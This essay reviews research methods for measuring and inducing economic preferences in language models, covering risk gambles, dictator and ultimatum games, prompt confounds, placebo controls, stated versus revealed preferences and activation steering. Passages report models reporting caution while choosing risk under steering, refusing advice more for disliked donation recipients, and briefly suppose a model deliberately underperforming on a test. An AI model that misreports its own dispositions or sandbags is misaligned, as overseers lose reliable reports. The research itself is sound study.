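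The rule is hard to apply to risk because a certainty equivalent reflects both how much the chooser values additional units of a good and how the chooser feels about uncertainty. Opus 5 valued the token gamble at 9.1 tokens when the tokens had no use and at about 8.6 when they bought it processor cores. It may be more careful with real resources, or it may assume that the first ten cores help more than the next ten, which would make a sure ten attractive even to someone who doesn't mind risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge this confound but did not try to remove it.

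It would help to use a method from experimental economics in which the rewards are chances of winning a single prize. Suppose each token gives the model a 5% chance of receiving 1,000 cores. Ten tokens for sure and an even chance of 20 tokens or none then both give a 50% chance of winning the cores. Anyone who follows expected utility theory and wants the cores should value the gamble at exactly 10 tokens, however quickly the value of additional cores falls, because there is only one prize. If Opus 5 moved back to the risk-neutral answer, its earlier caution came from the falling value of additional cores. If it stayed at 8.6, it would either have an aversion to risk that no utility function for cores can explain, or have failed to combine the two stages of chance. People often fail at that too, so the researcher should also ask the model for its overall chance of winning under each option.

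## Recognised experiments, social desirability and confounded prompts

A model may split a pot equally without weighing the two payoffs. It may have recognised the dictator game and be repeating the published result, or it may be giving the answer that people approve of or that the wording suggests the researcher wants. It may also have assumed something the prompt leaves out, for example that the other player is poor. Any of these could produce the same answer in twenty rewordings and in several standard games. To rule one out, a researcher has to change the prompt so that this explanation and the preference predict different choices.

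### Adviser or player

Cook and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models favour answers that win approval. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable once it could detect that someone might judge its answers. In a dictator game, the likeable answer is a generous one, so a large offer may reflect this bias towards social approval rather than inequity aversion.

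One test is to change who gets the credit for being generous. Cook and colleagues described the game in three ways. The model advised Player A, was Player A, or divided the pot with the user. Their regressions imply these offers for a small pot when the prompt asks for no justification:

| Model | Advising Player A | As Player A | Sharing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
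| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |

Mistral Small 3.1 advised Player A to offer about 1% of the pot but offered about 44% when playing Player A itself, which looks like generosity for the sake of appearances. But the adviser's prompt ends with a reminder that Player A wants the highest possible number of points, and the other two prompts do not. The comparison therefore changes both the role and the goal. Two more prompts would separate the two effects, one asking for advice without the reminder and one giving the model the role of Player A with the reminder.

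The last column tests for flattery. If a model gives in order to please the user, it should give most when the user is the recipient. Llama 4 Maverick fits this pattern, but the two Mistral models gave the user much less than they gave Player B. The Player A prompt, unlike the user prompt, calls the situation "a bargaining game", so the Mistral models' larger offers to Player B may come from recognising a famous experiment.

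### Recalling the experiment

Some models refer to the literature openly. Phi 4 justified one offer as "drawing from insights in game theory", and when the researchers pressed it on why it had not chosen the selfish option, it replied that its choice was closer to human behaviour. Gemma 3 also referred to the literature, but to justify offering nothing. Either answer could be recalled from training data, since the literature contains both the selfish prediction and the more generous results.

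The usual advice for human experiments may make this worse. Economists write neutral instructions so that subjects don't bring in outside attitudes. Wang and colleagues give the example of a market experiment in which people trade a single unnamed commodity. But neutral wording about "Player A", "Player B" and a pot rarely appears outside published experiments, so it is easy to recognise.

Cook and colleagues tried to avoid recognition by masking the game, which means changing the story while keeping the payoffs. In one version the user has come back from Japan with yen and can exchange them at full value or offer them to an acquaintance at a discount. If the acquaintance declines, the user still gets full value. The discount takes the place of the dictator's gift, so the selfish answer is again zero. Another version has a currency trader and an institutional buyer. The next table compares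 the original game with the yen sale, again for a small pot and no justification:

| Model | Game, as adviser | Yen, as adviser | Game, first person | Yen, first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 51% | 15% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 36% | 31% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 34% | 24% |

Most offers fell, some by a lot. The two Llama 4 models offered nothing in either currency version, but they were asked for advice in both, and as advisers in the original game they had already offered only 1% or 2%. The adviser role therefore explains most of their drop from an equal split.

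Cook and colleagues judge from the models' written reasoning that masking works at least partly by drawing attention away from the academic literature. They don't claim to have separated knowledge from preference, and the yen sale can't separate them because it also changes who owns the money. In the dictator game, the pot "must be divided between us" and belongs to nobody yet. In the yen sale, the user already owns the yen, and selling them at the market rate treats nobody unfairly. Even a chooser who cares a great deal about equality could therefore offer half of the pot but no discount on the yen. A better mask would keep the money unowned, for instance by having one of two cousins divide an inheritance left to both.

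Cook and colleagues also suggest that offers fall because the masks imply more social distance, which makes people less generous. They tested closeness directly in the yen sale by replacing the acquaintance with a best friend, but no model offered the friend a reliably larger discount.

They masked the job-search task too, because many models had immediately recognised it as McCall's. Mistral Small 3.1's estimated discount factor was about 0.18 in a version about selling a financial instrument and about 0.64 in the job version, while Phi 4's fell from about 0.58 to 0.20. These estimates probably don't measure patience. Both prompts tell the model to collect as much money as possible before a random end, so a model that followed the instructions would discount the future only for the chance that the game stops.

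### Changing the payoffs

A researcher can also keep a famous game recognisable but change the payoffs so that the published behaviour is no longer profitable. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models this way, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, people often defect in the last round, when their partner can no longer retaliate. In the altered version, cooperating earned more in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen 3 32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in the last round 32% of the time. The payoffs were the same in the last round as in the others, so the model was probably repeating a pattern from the usual game.

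In the altered ultimatum game, a responder who refused an offer got 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing. Each model answered a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. A responder who wants the most points should refuse every offer up to 37 and accept 45 or more, and gets the same either way at 40. People in the ordinary game often refuse offers below about a third of the points, so only offers between roughly 30 and 40 distinguish a model that recalls the ordinary game from one that calculates its payoff.

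Bin Tareaf found that one of the twelve models, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, put its threshold where the payoffs required. Qwen 2.5 7B arguably did as well. Its threshold moved from 33 to 40, which Bin Tareaf counts as only part of the way, but a model that refuses 40 points to receive 40 loses nothing. Qwen 3 8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusal was worth 40.

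Bin Tareaf's clearest case of a remembered threshold is Qwen 3 32B, which refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37. A mild dislike of being ahead would produce the same choices. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, refusing leaves the responder 40 points ahead and is worth 40 − 40β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. With a guilt parameter β of 0.2, that is 32, so a responder with no envy refuses 30 and accepts 33. The same responder would accept any offer in the ordinary game, where Qwen 3 32B had no threshold. Giving both players 40 points after a refusal would distinguish the two explanations. Refusal would then produce equality, so inequity aversion could only push the threshold above 40, while a remembered threshold would stay near a third.

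Asking a model whether it recognises the game is easier but a poor substitute. When Bin Tareaf asked this in a separate session, the answers predicted none of the behaviour.

### What a prompt leaves unsaid

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, identified a problem that would remain even if a model had never read about an experiment. They asked GPT-4o mini to play a customer deciding whether to buy each of 40 grocery products at eleven prices, from zero to twice the regular price. Each prompt gave only one price. As the price rose, the model bought more often at first and then less often. The 991 people who answered the same questions bought less as the price rose.

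A person in a pricing experiment already has an income, a memory of last week's price and a shop to buy from. When a researcher assigns prices at random, these are the same on average at every price. For a simulated customer, the model has to supply these details, and it infers them partly from the price in the prompt. Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in what the customer had paid last time, what a competing brand cost and how many days remained until the product expired. All three rose with the price in the prompt, so raising the price also changed the customer's past and the other conditions of the purchase.

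In symbols, let purchases be Y = βD + U, where D is the price, β is its true effect and U is everything the prompt leaves out. The slope that a researcher measures is

β + Cov(U, D)/Var(D).

Random assignment makes the covariance zero for people but not for the model, and collecting more answers doesn't change that. Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt, which can be read as a question about what customers do when an experimenter sets the price at $5, or about what they do in shops where the price happens to be $5. These questions have different answers, so no model, however capable, can get both right from the same prompt.

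The same thing can happen with a prompt about risk. Suppose a model always chooses like someone with logarithmic utility over total wealth, which is a relative risk aversion of 1, and must value an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. With no other information, it assumes savings of $20,000. The gamble is then worth

√(20,000 × 21,000) − 20,000 = $494.

Now the researcher adds "You are a cautious investor", and the model answers as if for a retiree with $1,000 in savings. The gamble is then worth √(1,000 × 2,000) − 1,000, or $414. The researcher applies the usual formula to the prize alone and calculates a risk aversion of 0.02 without the sentence and 0.21 with it. The researcher concludes that the sentence made the model more risk-averse, but it changed only the assumed savings.

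Researchers can use Gui and Toubia's fill-in questions to check whether the sentence changes the savings the model assumes. They can have the model complete "Your savings are $___" with and without the sentence. If the amounts differ, they can state the same savings in both prompts.

However, stating more facts can make the simulation less realistic. When Gui and Toubia gave the price of a competing drink, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost the same or less and never if it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive to prices. In another test, they described real survey participants to the model and added their traits step by step. The average error in predicted purchase probabilities fell from 0.225 with 14 demographic facts to 0.097 once the description also included how readily the person spent money, then climbed to about 0.2 as they added more traits. Adding the person's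 measured risk aversion caused the largest single increase. It seems best to state only the facts that should matter under the theory, which for a gamble include wealth.

### Disclosing the design

Gui and Toubia propose telling the model how the experiment works. Their prompt asks the model to act as an expert predicting customers' answers. It explains that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. Disclosure reduced the error in every GPT model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Even the lower figure is poor, because answering "50%" every time can't produce an average error above 0.5. Fine-tuning on human answers reduced the error much further, to 0.134 without disclosure and 0.113 with the design disclosed in both training and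 testing.

The comparison before fine-tuning has the same flaw as the adviser test, because the prompt that discloses the design also changes the model's role from customer to expert. A similar change of role was enough to move GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial in the study by Saponara and colleagues. Testing an expert prompt that leaves out the design and a customer prompt that includes it would show how much of the gain comes from disclosure.

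A more basic objection is that researchers keep human subjects unaware of an experiment's design because knowing it could change their behaviour. A model told that it is in a pricing experiment may likewise just reproduce the falling demand curve from textbooks. One reply relies on a study by Mummolo and Peterson with more than 12,000 participants, cited in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. Another is that Gui and Toubia's prompt describes the random prices without stating a hypothesis, and the imagined customer knows about neither, so an accurate prediction of the customer's behaviour would not include any wish to please the researcher. The second reply is better because there is now direct evidence that models can react to a named experiment in ways that Mummolo and Peterson's participants did not.

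### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduces PsyAgentBench, a benchmark that runs classic psychology experiments on language models. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and the task was either the textbook version or one with the same structure but invented content. Bose ran each combination with no persona, an agreeable persona and a disagreeable persona.

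The table shows results from four of the five completed experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, run without a persona. Conformity is how often the model repeated a wrong answer about the length of a line after five scripted participants had all given it. Framing is the drop, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the sure option when the prompt described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. Anchoring is how far an estimate moved towards an arbitrary number, where 100 means all the way. Sunk cost is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model continued a failing project when money had already been spent on it.

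| Experiment | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0 | 0 | 83 | 39 | 37 |
| Framing | 2 | 2 | 62 | 79 | 50 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 95 | 0 | 101 | 49 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Framing matters most for economic preferences. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model almost always took the sure option, whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. When the prompt named the experiment, the model took the sure option 99% of the time for gains and 38% for losses in the textbook version. Adding one line to the prompt therefore changes whether a researcher reports a steady preference for certainty or the typical human reversal between gains and losses.

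The effect was larger with invented content, which memory of the textbook numbers can't explain. The model may instead have learned what framing experiments in general are supposed to show. When the prompt named the experiment, the disagreeable persona ("comfortable disagreeing with others") reversed the effect to −32 points in the textbook version and −46 in the invented one, as if the model had inferred the expected result and given the opposite answer.

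Naming the experiment did not always matter. It made no difference to two Llama models in the conformity test, the only test that Bose ran on more than one model, and it had little effect on anchoring. In the anchoring test, the model ignored the arbitrary number when it knew the true answer and adopted the number when the quantity was invented, which is reasonable when the prompt contains no other information. The sunk-cost result is less informative because the task stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective.

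Each version also used only one scenario. The label may work as an instruction, since "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity". Bose proposes testing this with a false label, such as telling the model that the line task is a study of anchoring. If the model still conformed, the word "conformity" would not be the cause.

For a study of preferences, it therefore seems safest to disclose how the amounts were chosen and to leave out the experiment's name and purpose. If the aim is to measure the model's own preferences rather than predict people's choices, the prompt should also keep the model in the role of the chooser. A line such as "A computer drew these amounts at random, and they are unrelated to your savings" would explain the amounts while still addressing the model as the chooser.

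### Control prompts and placebos

In the fifth experiment, the model divided points between members of its own group and another group. In the named textbook version, it refused 24% of the time without a persona, 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one. Comparing only the agreeable persona with no persona would therefore make the drop in refusals look specific to agreeableness.

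The proper control for a preference prompt is therefore a placebo, a sentence of the same length, form and tone about something irrelevant to the task. "It is a Tuesday", which Mikaelson and colleagues added to their gamble, is too bland for this, because it doesn't tell the model anything about itself. These sentences would make a better set for a lottery task:

| Added sentence | What its effect on choices would show |
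|---|---|
| "You strongly prefer certainty to risk." | The full effect of the preference prompt |
| "You strongly prefer mornings to evenings." | The effect of any firm statement about the model's tastes |
| "This study measures attitudes to risk." | The effect of revealing the topic |
| "This study measures attitudes to music." | The effect of mentioning a study at all |

The estimate of interest is the difference between the first two rows. Everything else must stay the same in all four rows: the model's role, its stated goal, who receives the money, who owned it before, the assumed wealth, the order of the options and the position of the added sentence. Cook and colleagues' adviser prompt does not hold the goal constant, and their yen sale does not hold ownership constant.

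Tone matters most for fairness, because "fair" is a word of praise. A suitable placebo for "You only care about fairness between players" is "You only care about honesty between players", since honesty is equally admirable but doesn't affect how to divide money. If the model gives away as much with the second prompt as with the first, it is responding to a request to be good rather than to fairness in particular.

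A placebo still can't show whether the model adopted the preference or followed the hint in the preference prompt, because the placebo contains no hint about risk or fairness. The researcher can separate these two explanations by adding a hint in the opposite direction. If "You strongly prefer certainty to risk" keeps its effect when the next line reads "The researchers expect you to gamble", the model can't be choosing cautiously to confirm the researchers' expectations.

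## What models report and what they choose

After adding "You are risk-averse" to a prompt, a researcher could ask the model whether it is risk-averse. This manipulation check takes one question instead of hundreds of lottery choices. But the model can answer "yes" just by repeating its prompt, so the answer is informative only if models' reports about themselves usually match their choices.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. People's answers to questionnaires about risk hardly agree with their choices in behavioural tasks, so there is little reason to assume that models' reports and choices agree.

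### General principles and concrete cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared stated and revealed preferences in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote 23 questions about general principles, such as whether pay should depend on how much an employee contributes, and worded each one 11 ways. The stated preference is the share of answers that favour a principle. They then gave the models concrete situations with two options, one for each competing principle. The revealed preference is the share of choices that follow the principle.

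Suppose a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 general answers but follows it in only 5 of 10 concrete choices. The absolute deviation is |0.5 − 0.818|, or 0.318. Gu and colleagues also calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the stated shares p predict the revealed shares q:

D = Σ qᵢ log₁₀(qᵢ / (pᵢ + 0.001)).

The sum runs over the two principles, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. In the example, D is 0.111. The averages by category were these:

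| Category | General questions | Concrete prompts | GPT-4.1: deviation | GPT-4.1: divergence | Gemini: deviation | Gemini: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 6 | 39 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Fairness | 5 | 23 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reciprocity | 4 | 23 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The divergences can't support Gu and colleagues' conclusion that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply than Gemini's, because they are calculated from the same answers as the absolute deviations. A divergence is large mainly when the stated answers are nearly unanimous. A drop from 100% to 80% gives a divergence of 0.38, while a drop from 60% to 40% gives 0.03. One risk question, on which GPT-4.1 always endorsed a principle and then never followed it, accounts for 60% of GPT-4.1's average divergence on risk.

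Some of the deviations aren't contradictions either. One concrete prompt offers $50 for sure or an even chance of $100, and a variant adds that most players recently chose the gamble. A risk-neutral chooser has no reason to prefer either option, so both answers fit a stated preference for risk neutrality. In the prompt about pay, a colleague who contributed less than others demands equal bonuses, and the model has to guess the colleague's motives rather than decide how to divide the pay.

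The researchers left out a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because about 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, although it did choose in the concrete situations. A manipulation check based on general questions would have failed for this model even if its choices followed a clear pattern.

### Personality prompts

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) went beyond default preferences in *The Personality Illusion*, testing whether a persona prompt changes reports and behaviour together. They told twelve models, from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o, to be either agreeable or self-controlled. The models then filled in personality questionnaires. For the agreeable persona, the behavioural test was whether the model gave up its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed. For the self-controlled persona, it was the Columbia Card Task, a standard test of risk-taking.

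In the card task, a player faces 32 face-down cards and decides how many to turn over. Most cards add points, but a few are loss cards, which end the round with a large penalty. Suppose there is one loss card, each of the others adds 30 points, and the loss card wipes out these gains and costs another 250. Committing to k cards then gives an expected score of

[30k(32 − k) − 250k] / 32,

which is highest at 12 cards. Someone who turns over fewer is risk-averse and someone who turns over more is risk-seeking, provided that both understand the odds.

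Han and colleagues calculated how well each measure predicted whether the prompt contained the persona. A one-standard-deviation increase in reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was present by 37 to 81, depending on how they phrased the persona. The same increase in how much the model gave way to the user multiplied the odds by 0.95 to 1.38. For the self-controlled persona, reported self-control multiplied the odds by 9 to 18, and risk-taking multiplied them by 0.87 to 1.22, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

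A questionnaire would therefore have confirmed that the self-control prompt worked, even though it had no visible effect in the card task. But self-control differs from risk aversion, since a disciplined player might work out that 12 cards is best and turn over more than a nervous one. We can therefore infer little from this result about a prompt that names risk.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaced questions about broad traits with questions about the task itself. In a card game, for example, the model rated how strongly it intended to turn over cards carefully, rather than how cautious it was in general. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions across 11 models correlated with behaviour at 0.22 in the card task and 0.47 in the test of giving way to the user. Personality traits correlated with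 behaviour at 0.07 at most. In people, the correlation between intentions and behaviour is about 0.47.

Putting the questionnaire and the task in one conversation makes the check partly circular, though. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, even though the prompt didn't tell them to. Asking "Do you intend to be careful?" before the card task may therefore induce the caution that the researcher wants to verify. When the two were in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared for most models. Persona prompts made the questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but did not make behaviour match them.

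### Steering reports and choices separately

The gap between what a model reports and what it chooses may arise only because a questionnaire and a card game are very different prompts. To rule this out, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used activation steering to make the same internal change to a model during both tasks. The control vectors that shifted dictator-game offers relied on the same method. If a single disposition produced both the reports and the choices, a steering direction that changed one should also change the other.

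They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3. Besides the card task, the models played a balloon task, in which each pump adds money until the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. The model chooses a number of cards or pumps in advance, and the measure of risk-taking is the log odds that this number is more than half of the maximum. This measure shows whether risk-taking rises or falls, but doesn't give a coefficient of risk aversion.

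On one questionnaire, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races. The other is a general personality inventory that has no questions about risk. The researchers scored it by how closely the answers match the profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be outgoing, open to experience, and low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism.

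They built directions in nine ways, again by contrasting the model's activations under two conditions. The contrasts came from four sources:

- Task instructions either command the model to "Take maximum risks" in the game or state an intention to follow a gain-seeking strategy, with a cautious counterpart for each.
- The model's own choices need no instruction. The contrast is between card layouts on which the model would turn over many cards and layouts on which it would turn over few, and likewise for pumps.
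- Risk descriptions portray a person who loves thrills or speculative stocks, without mentioning either game.
- Personality profiles describe someone outgoing, careless and calm, without mentioning risk.

The effect of a direction is the difference between the model's answers with the direction added and with it subtracted. The unit is the standard deviation of the same difference for random directions. A direction passes if its average effect is more than 3.5 units away from the random average, in the intended direction. The median effects were:

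| Source of the direction | Methods | Effect on behaviour | Effect on reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Across four models and two tasks, the five methods that describe a person passed in none of the 40 behavioural combinations. On the two questionnaires, they passed in 31 of 40. The own-choice directions passed in all 16 behavioural combinations but barely affected the reports. Only task instructions worked on both behaviour and reports, passing in 11 of 16 combinations on behaviour and 24 of 32 on reports. Raising the dose to as much as eight times the normal one did not change this pattern.

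The own-choice directions keep only 7% of their effect on the other game, although they look like the best candidates for a risk preference on the game they were built from. One direction built from card choices raised the log odds by 0.85 for cards and 0.12 for pumps, so it seems to represent "many cards" more than "more risk".

### Risk or just a larger number

Task instructions have a similar problem, because the command to take maximum risks continues with "Flip as many cards as possible". Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve more directions from surface features, such as the contrast between "Always turn over many cards" and the same sentence with "few", and removed from the steering directions anything they shared with these. The directions built from task instructions then kept 32% of their behavioural effect and no longer passed at any dose, while the own-choice directions kept 74%.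 The many-cards direction alone shifted behaviour in the card task about one and a half times as far as the direction built from the command to take risks.

The researchers call this a shortcut, which may be a little harsh, because taking more risk in this game means turning over more cards. Subtracting the quantity therefore also subtracts part of the policy. A better test would be to ask the model how many cards to leave face down. A risk-seeking model should then name a small number, while a model that only responds to the quantity cue should name a large one.

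### The same texts as prompts

Most people induce preferences with prompts, so the most useful part of the study for them is an appendix in which Kocielnik and colleagues put the same texts into the system prompt. They did this for seven of the directions on all four models. For each combination they calculated the behavioural share,

b / (|b| + |s|),

where b is the effect on behaviour and s the effect on reports. The median share was 0.51 for task instructions and 0.15 for descriptions of a person. At 0.15, the effect on reports is almost six times the effect on choices, so a questionnaire greatly exaggerates what such a prompt does.

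The result of 0 in 40, however, does not apply to prompts. At the normal dose, prompts typically had 11 times the effect of steering, and no prompt moved behaviour in the wrong direction. For the thrill-seeking description, steering moved behaviour only about 1% as much as the prompt did. Steering with risk descriptions had a median behavioural effect of 0.7 units, so an effect a hundred times larger would be about 70 units, well above the threshold of 3.5. This estimate is rough because the medians come from different sets of combinations, but the thrill-seeking prompt probably did make the models take more risk, though it changed their descriptions of themselves much more.

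The results for prompts that stated an intention are also encouraging. These prompts refer to a gain-seeking or loss-averse strategy without telling the model to pick a large or small number, yet their behavioural shares were 0.56 for the card version and 0.61 for the balloon version, compared with 0.36 and 0.52 for the explicit commands. In prompts, the effect on behaviour does not seem to depend on that quantity cue, although the wording still has to name the game.

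### Setting reports against behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues then mixed a direction B that changes behaviour with a direction S that changes reports:

v = (1 − w)B + swS,

rescaled to a fixed length. The weight w runs from 0.3 to 0.7. With s = 1 both parts push towards risk, and with s = −1 they push in opposite directions. If reports and choices depended on one shared direction, the two parts would partly cancel when s = −1, and whatever remained would still move both the same way.

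The reversed mixtures moved reports and behaviour in opposite directions in 77% of cases overall and in at least 69% in every model, compared with 8.5% for the aligned mixtures. Making a model report caution while taking more risk was about as easy as the reverse. The percentages count only the direction of each change, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. They also leave out two models' answers about risky activities, because S did not push those answers towards risk. Including them lowers the 77% to about 71%.

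This shows that a model can report caution while making riskier choices. Because the researchers chose and mixed the two directions to produce this combination, ordinary prompts may not produce it.

The study is also limited to one construct and four small models, which answered without reasoning first. Its measurements come from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, rather than from answers they wrote. This hardly matters for the questionnaires and the card task, where valid answers had at least 98% of the probability. In the balloon task, valid answers had only about 4%, so those results describe only the small fraction of responses that would be valid.

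The links between reported traits and behaviour may be more human-like in larger models. In Han and colleagues' data, these links ran in the same direction as in people 82% of the time for Qwen 3 235B, but only about half the time for small models, as expected by chance. Size doesn't guarantee that reports match behaviour, though, since the overall correlation in Kocielnik and colleagues' study of stated intentions was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

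### From preferences to advice

The best evidence that stated preferences predict later behaviour comes from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Five frontier models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and said which they preferred. In separate queries, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The rankings from the models' stated preferences and from their advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to distribute, the correlation between preferences and recommended amounts was 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they liked less. No prompt told the models to act on their preferences, and they could not see their earlier answers.

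But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are so similar that the correlation may mainly show that models answer similar questions alike. In a test less similar to the preference question, Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers in a reading test would earn money for one of the recipients. Two models did better for recipients they preferred, one did worse, and two showed no relationship. The differences were below one percentage point. An experiment on longer tasks with software tools found no effect, but it was too small to detect a weak one.

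I wouldn't expect a preference to show up strongly here anyway, because acting on it would mean getting some answers wrong on purpose. 

Consistency within one kind of question is weaker evidence of a preference than consistency across different kinds. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and these utilities predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind. Even so, the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap".

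### When a report can serve as a check

The steering results allow a rough estimate of how strongly a positive questionnaire result indicates a change in behaviour. For directions built from descriptions of a person, the questionnaires gave a positive result 78% of the time, although behaviour never passed the threshold. Even if they were positive every time behaviour did change, a positive result would multiply the odds of a change by only 1/0.78, or about 1.3. This would raise the probability of a change from 50% to 56%.

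A negative report is more useful with prompts. If a model denies being risk-averse right after reading "You are risk-averse", it has rejected or misread the instruction, or it avoids talking about its preferences, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The researcher should recheck the prompt. The model's choices may still have changed, because the own-choice directions altered behaviour without altering reports.

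A model's report is informative about its choices when it is a specific prediction that can turn out wrong. For example, a researcher could give the model the preference prompt and ask for the smallest sure amount it would take instead of a 50% chance of 20 tokens. In a separate conversation with the same prompt, the model would choose between that gamble and various sure amounts. If the amount it reports matches the amount implied by its choices across mild, strong and irrelevant prompts, the researcher can use the question in place of the full task to screen more prompts of that kind on that model.

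Even then, the model's report would only stand in for its choices on that task. Choices on one task are themselves an imperfect guide to choices on another. Abels and colleagues used their elicitation tasks to predict only the last round of the social dilemmas, where there are no later rounds to plan for, and the predictions were still wrong, most consistently about the model's own payoff. If a model correctly reports its certainty equivalent for tokens, that validates its report for the token gamble, and the researcher would need another check for investments.

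## Prompts tested against human choices

Researchers can check prompts against human choices without relying on what a model reports about itself. If they want the model to stand in for people, they can use a method called predictive validation, in which they write prompts based on a theory, find the ones that make the model choose as people did in one game, and keep those only if they also predict people's choices in other games.

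The last step is necessary because anyone who tries enough prompts will find one that fits the data. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of a $20 dictator game in which people offer between $6 and $9. The prompt "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" reproduces those offers but makes no sense when the pot is $5. Testing on held-back data, the usual protection against overfitting, doesn't reveal this problem because the held-back offers come from the same game and the prompt fits them too. Manning and Horton therefore validate their prompts on games with different rules.

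### Fitting a mixture of prompts

People differ, so one prompt can rarely reproduce a whole population. Manning and Horton start with a set of candidate prompts and record how often the model makes each choice under each of them. They then look for the weights w that bring the mixture

Σ w_θ P_θ

as close as possible to the human distribution. Here P_θ is the distribution of choices under prompt θ, and the weights are at least zero and add up to one.

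Suppose dictators with $20 can give $0, $5 or $10, and 30%, 20% and 50% of people choose these amounts. Under a selfish prompt, the model gives $0 in 80% of runs and $5 in the rest. Under a fairness prompt, it gives $5 in 20% of runs and $10 in the rest. If a mixture of the two prompts gives the selfish one weight w, the model gives $0 with probability 0.8w. This matches the human share of 30% when w is 0.375, and the other two shares then match as well.

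Three prompts that order the model to give exactly $0, $5 or $10 fit equally well, with weights of 30%, 20% and 50%. To tell the two sets apart, change the game so that the experimenter triples every gift. Giving $5 now leaves both players with $15. Suppose most people who want a fair division switch to $5, and the model under the fairness prompt does so in 90% of runs. With the old weights, the predictions are these:

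| Gift | People | Selfish and fairness prompts | Fixed-gift prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| $5 | 60% | 64% | 20% |
| $10 | 10% | 6% | 50% |

### How many steps players think ahead

Manning and Horton's main application concerns strategic reasoning, not a preference. In a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. According to level-k theory, a level-0 player requests 20, the obvious choice, a level-1 player expects this and requests 19, a level-2 player requests 18, and so on.

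The researchers turned this into ten prompts, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and ran each 100 times on GPT-4o. They fitted the prompts' weights to the requests of 108 students. The prompt for levels 1 to 3 received 47% of the weight, and the prompt for levels 0 to 5 received 34%. Most of the rest went to a prompt to pick low numbers at random and a prompt for level 0.

They then tested the mixture on two variants. In the "costless" variant, every request below 20 pays 17 shekels, so undercutting by more costs nothing extra. In the "cycle" variant, a player who requests 20 also wins the bonus against a player who requests 11. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human choices, which is zero for a perfect match.

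| Prompts | Original game | Costless | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Level-k mixture | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| "Always pick" a given number | 0 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The last row is the real counterpart of the fixed-gift prompts. Ten agents that each always pick one number can reproduce any distribution, but they produce the same distribution when the rules change. People's choices did change, with 12% requesting 19 in the original game and 40% in the costless variant. Without a prompt, GPT-4o requested 19 in 87% of runs of the original game, so its error is lower in the variants partly because people moved towards the answer it already gave most often.
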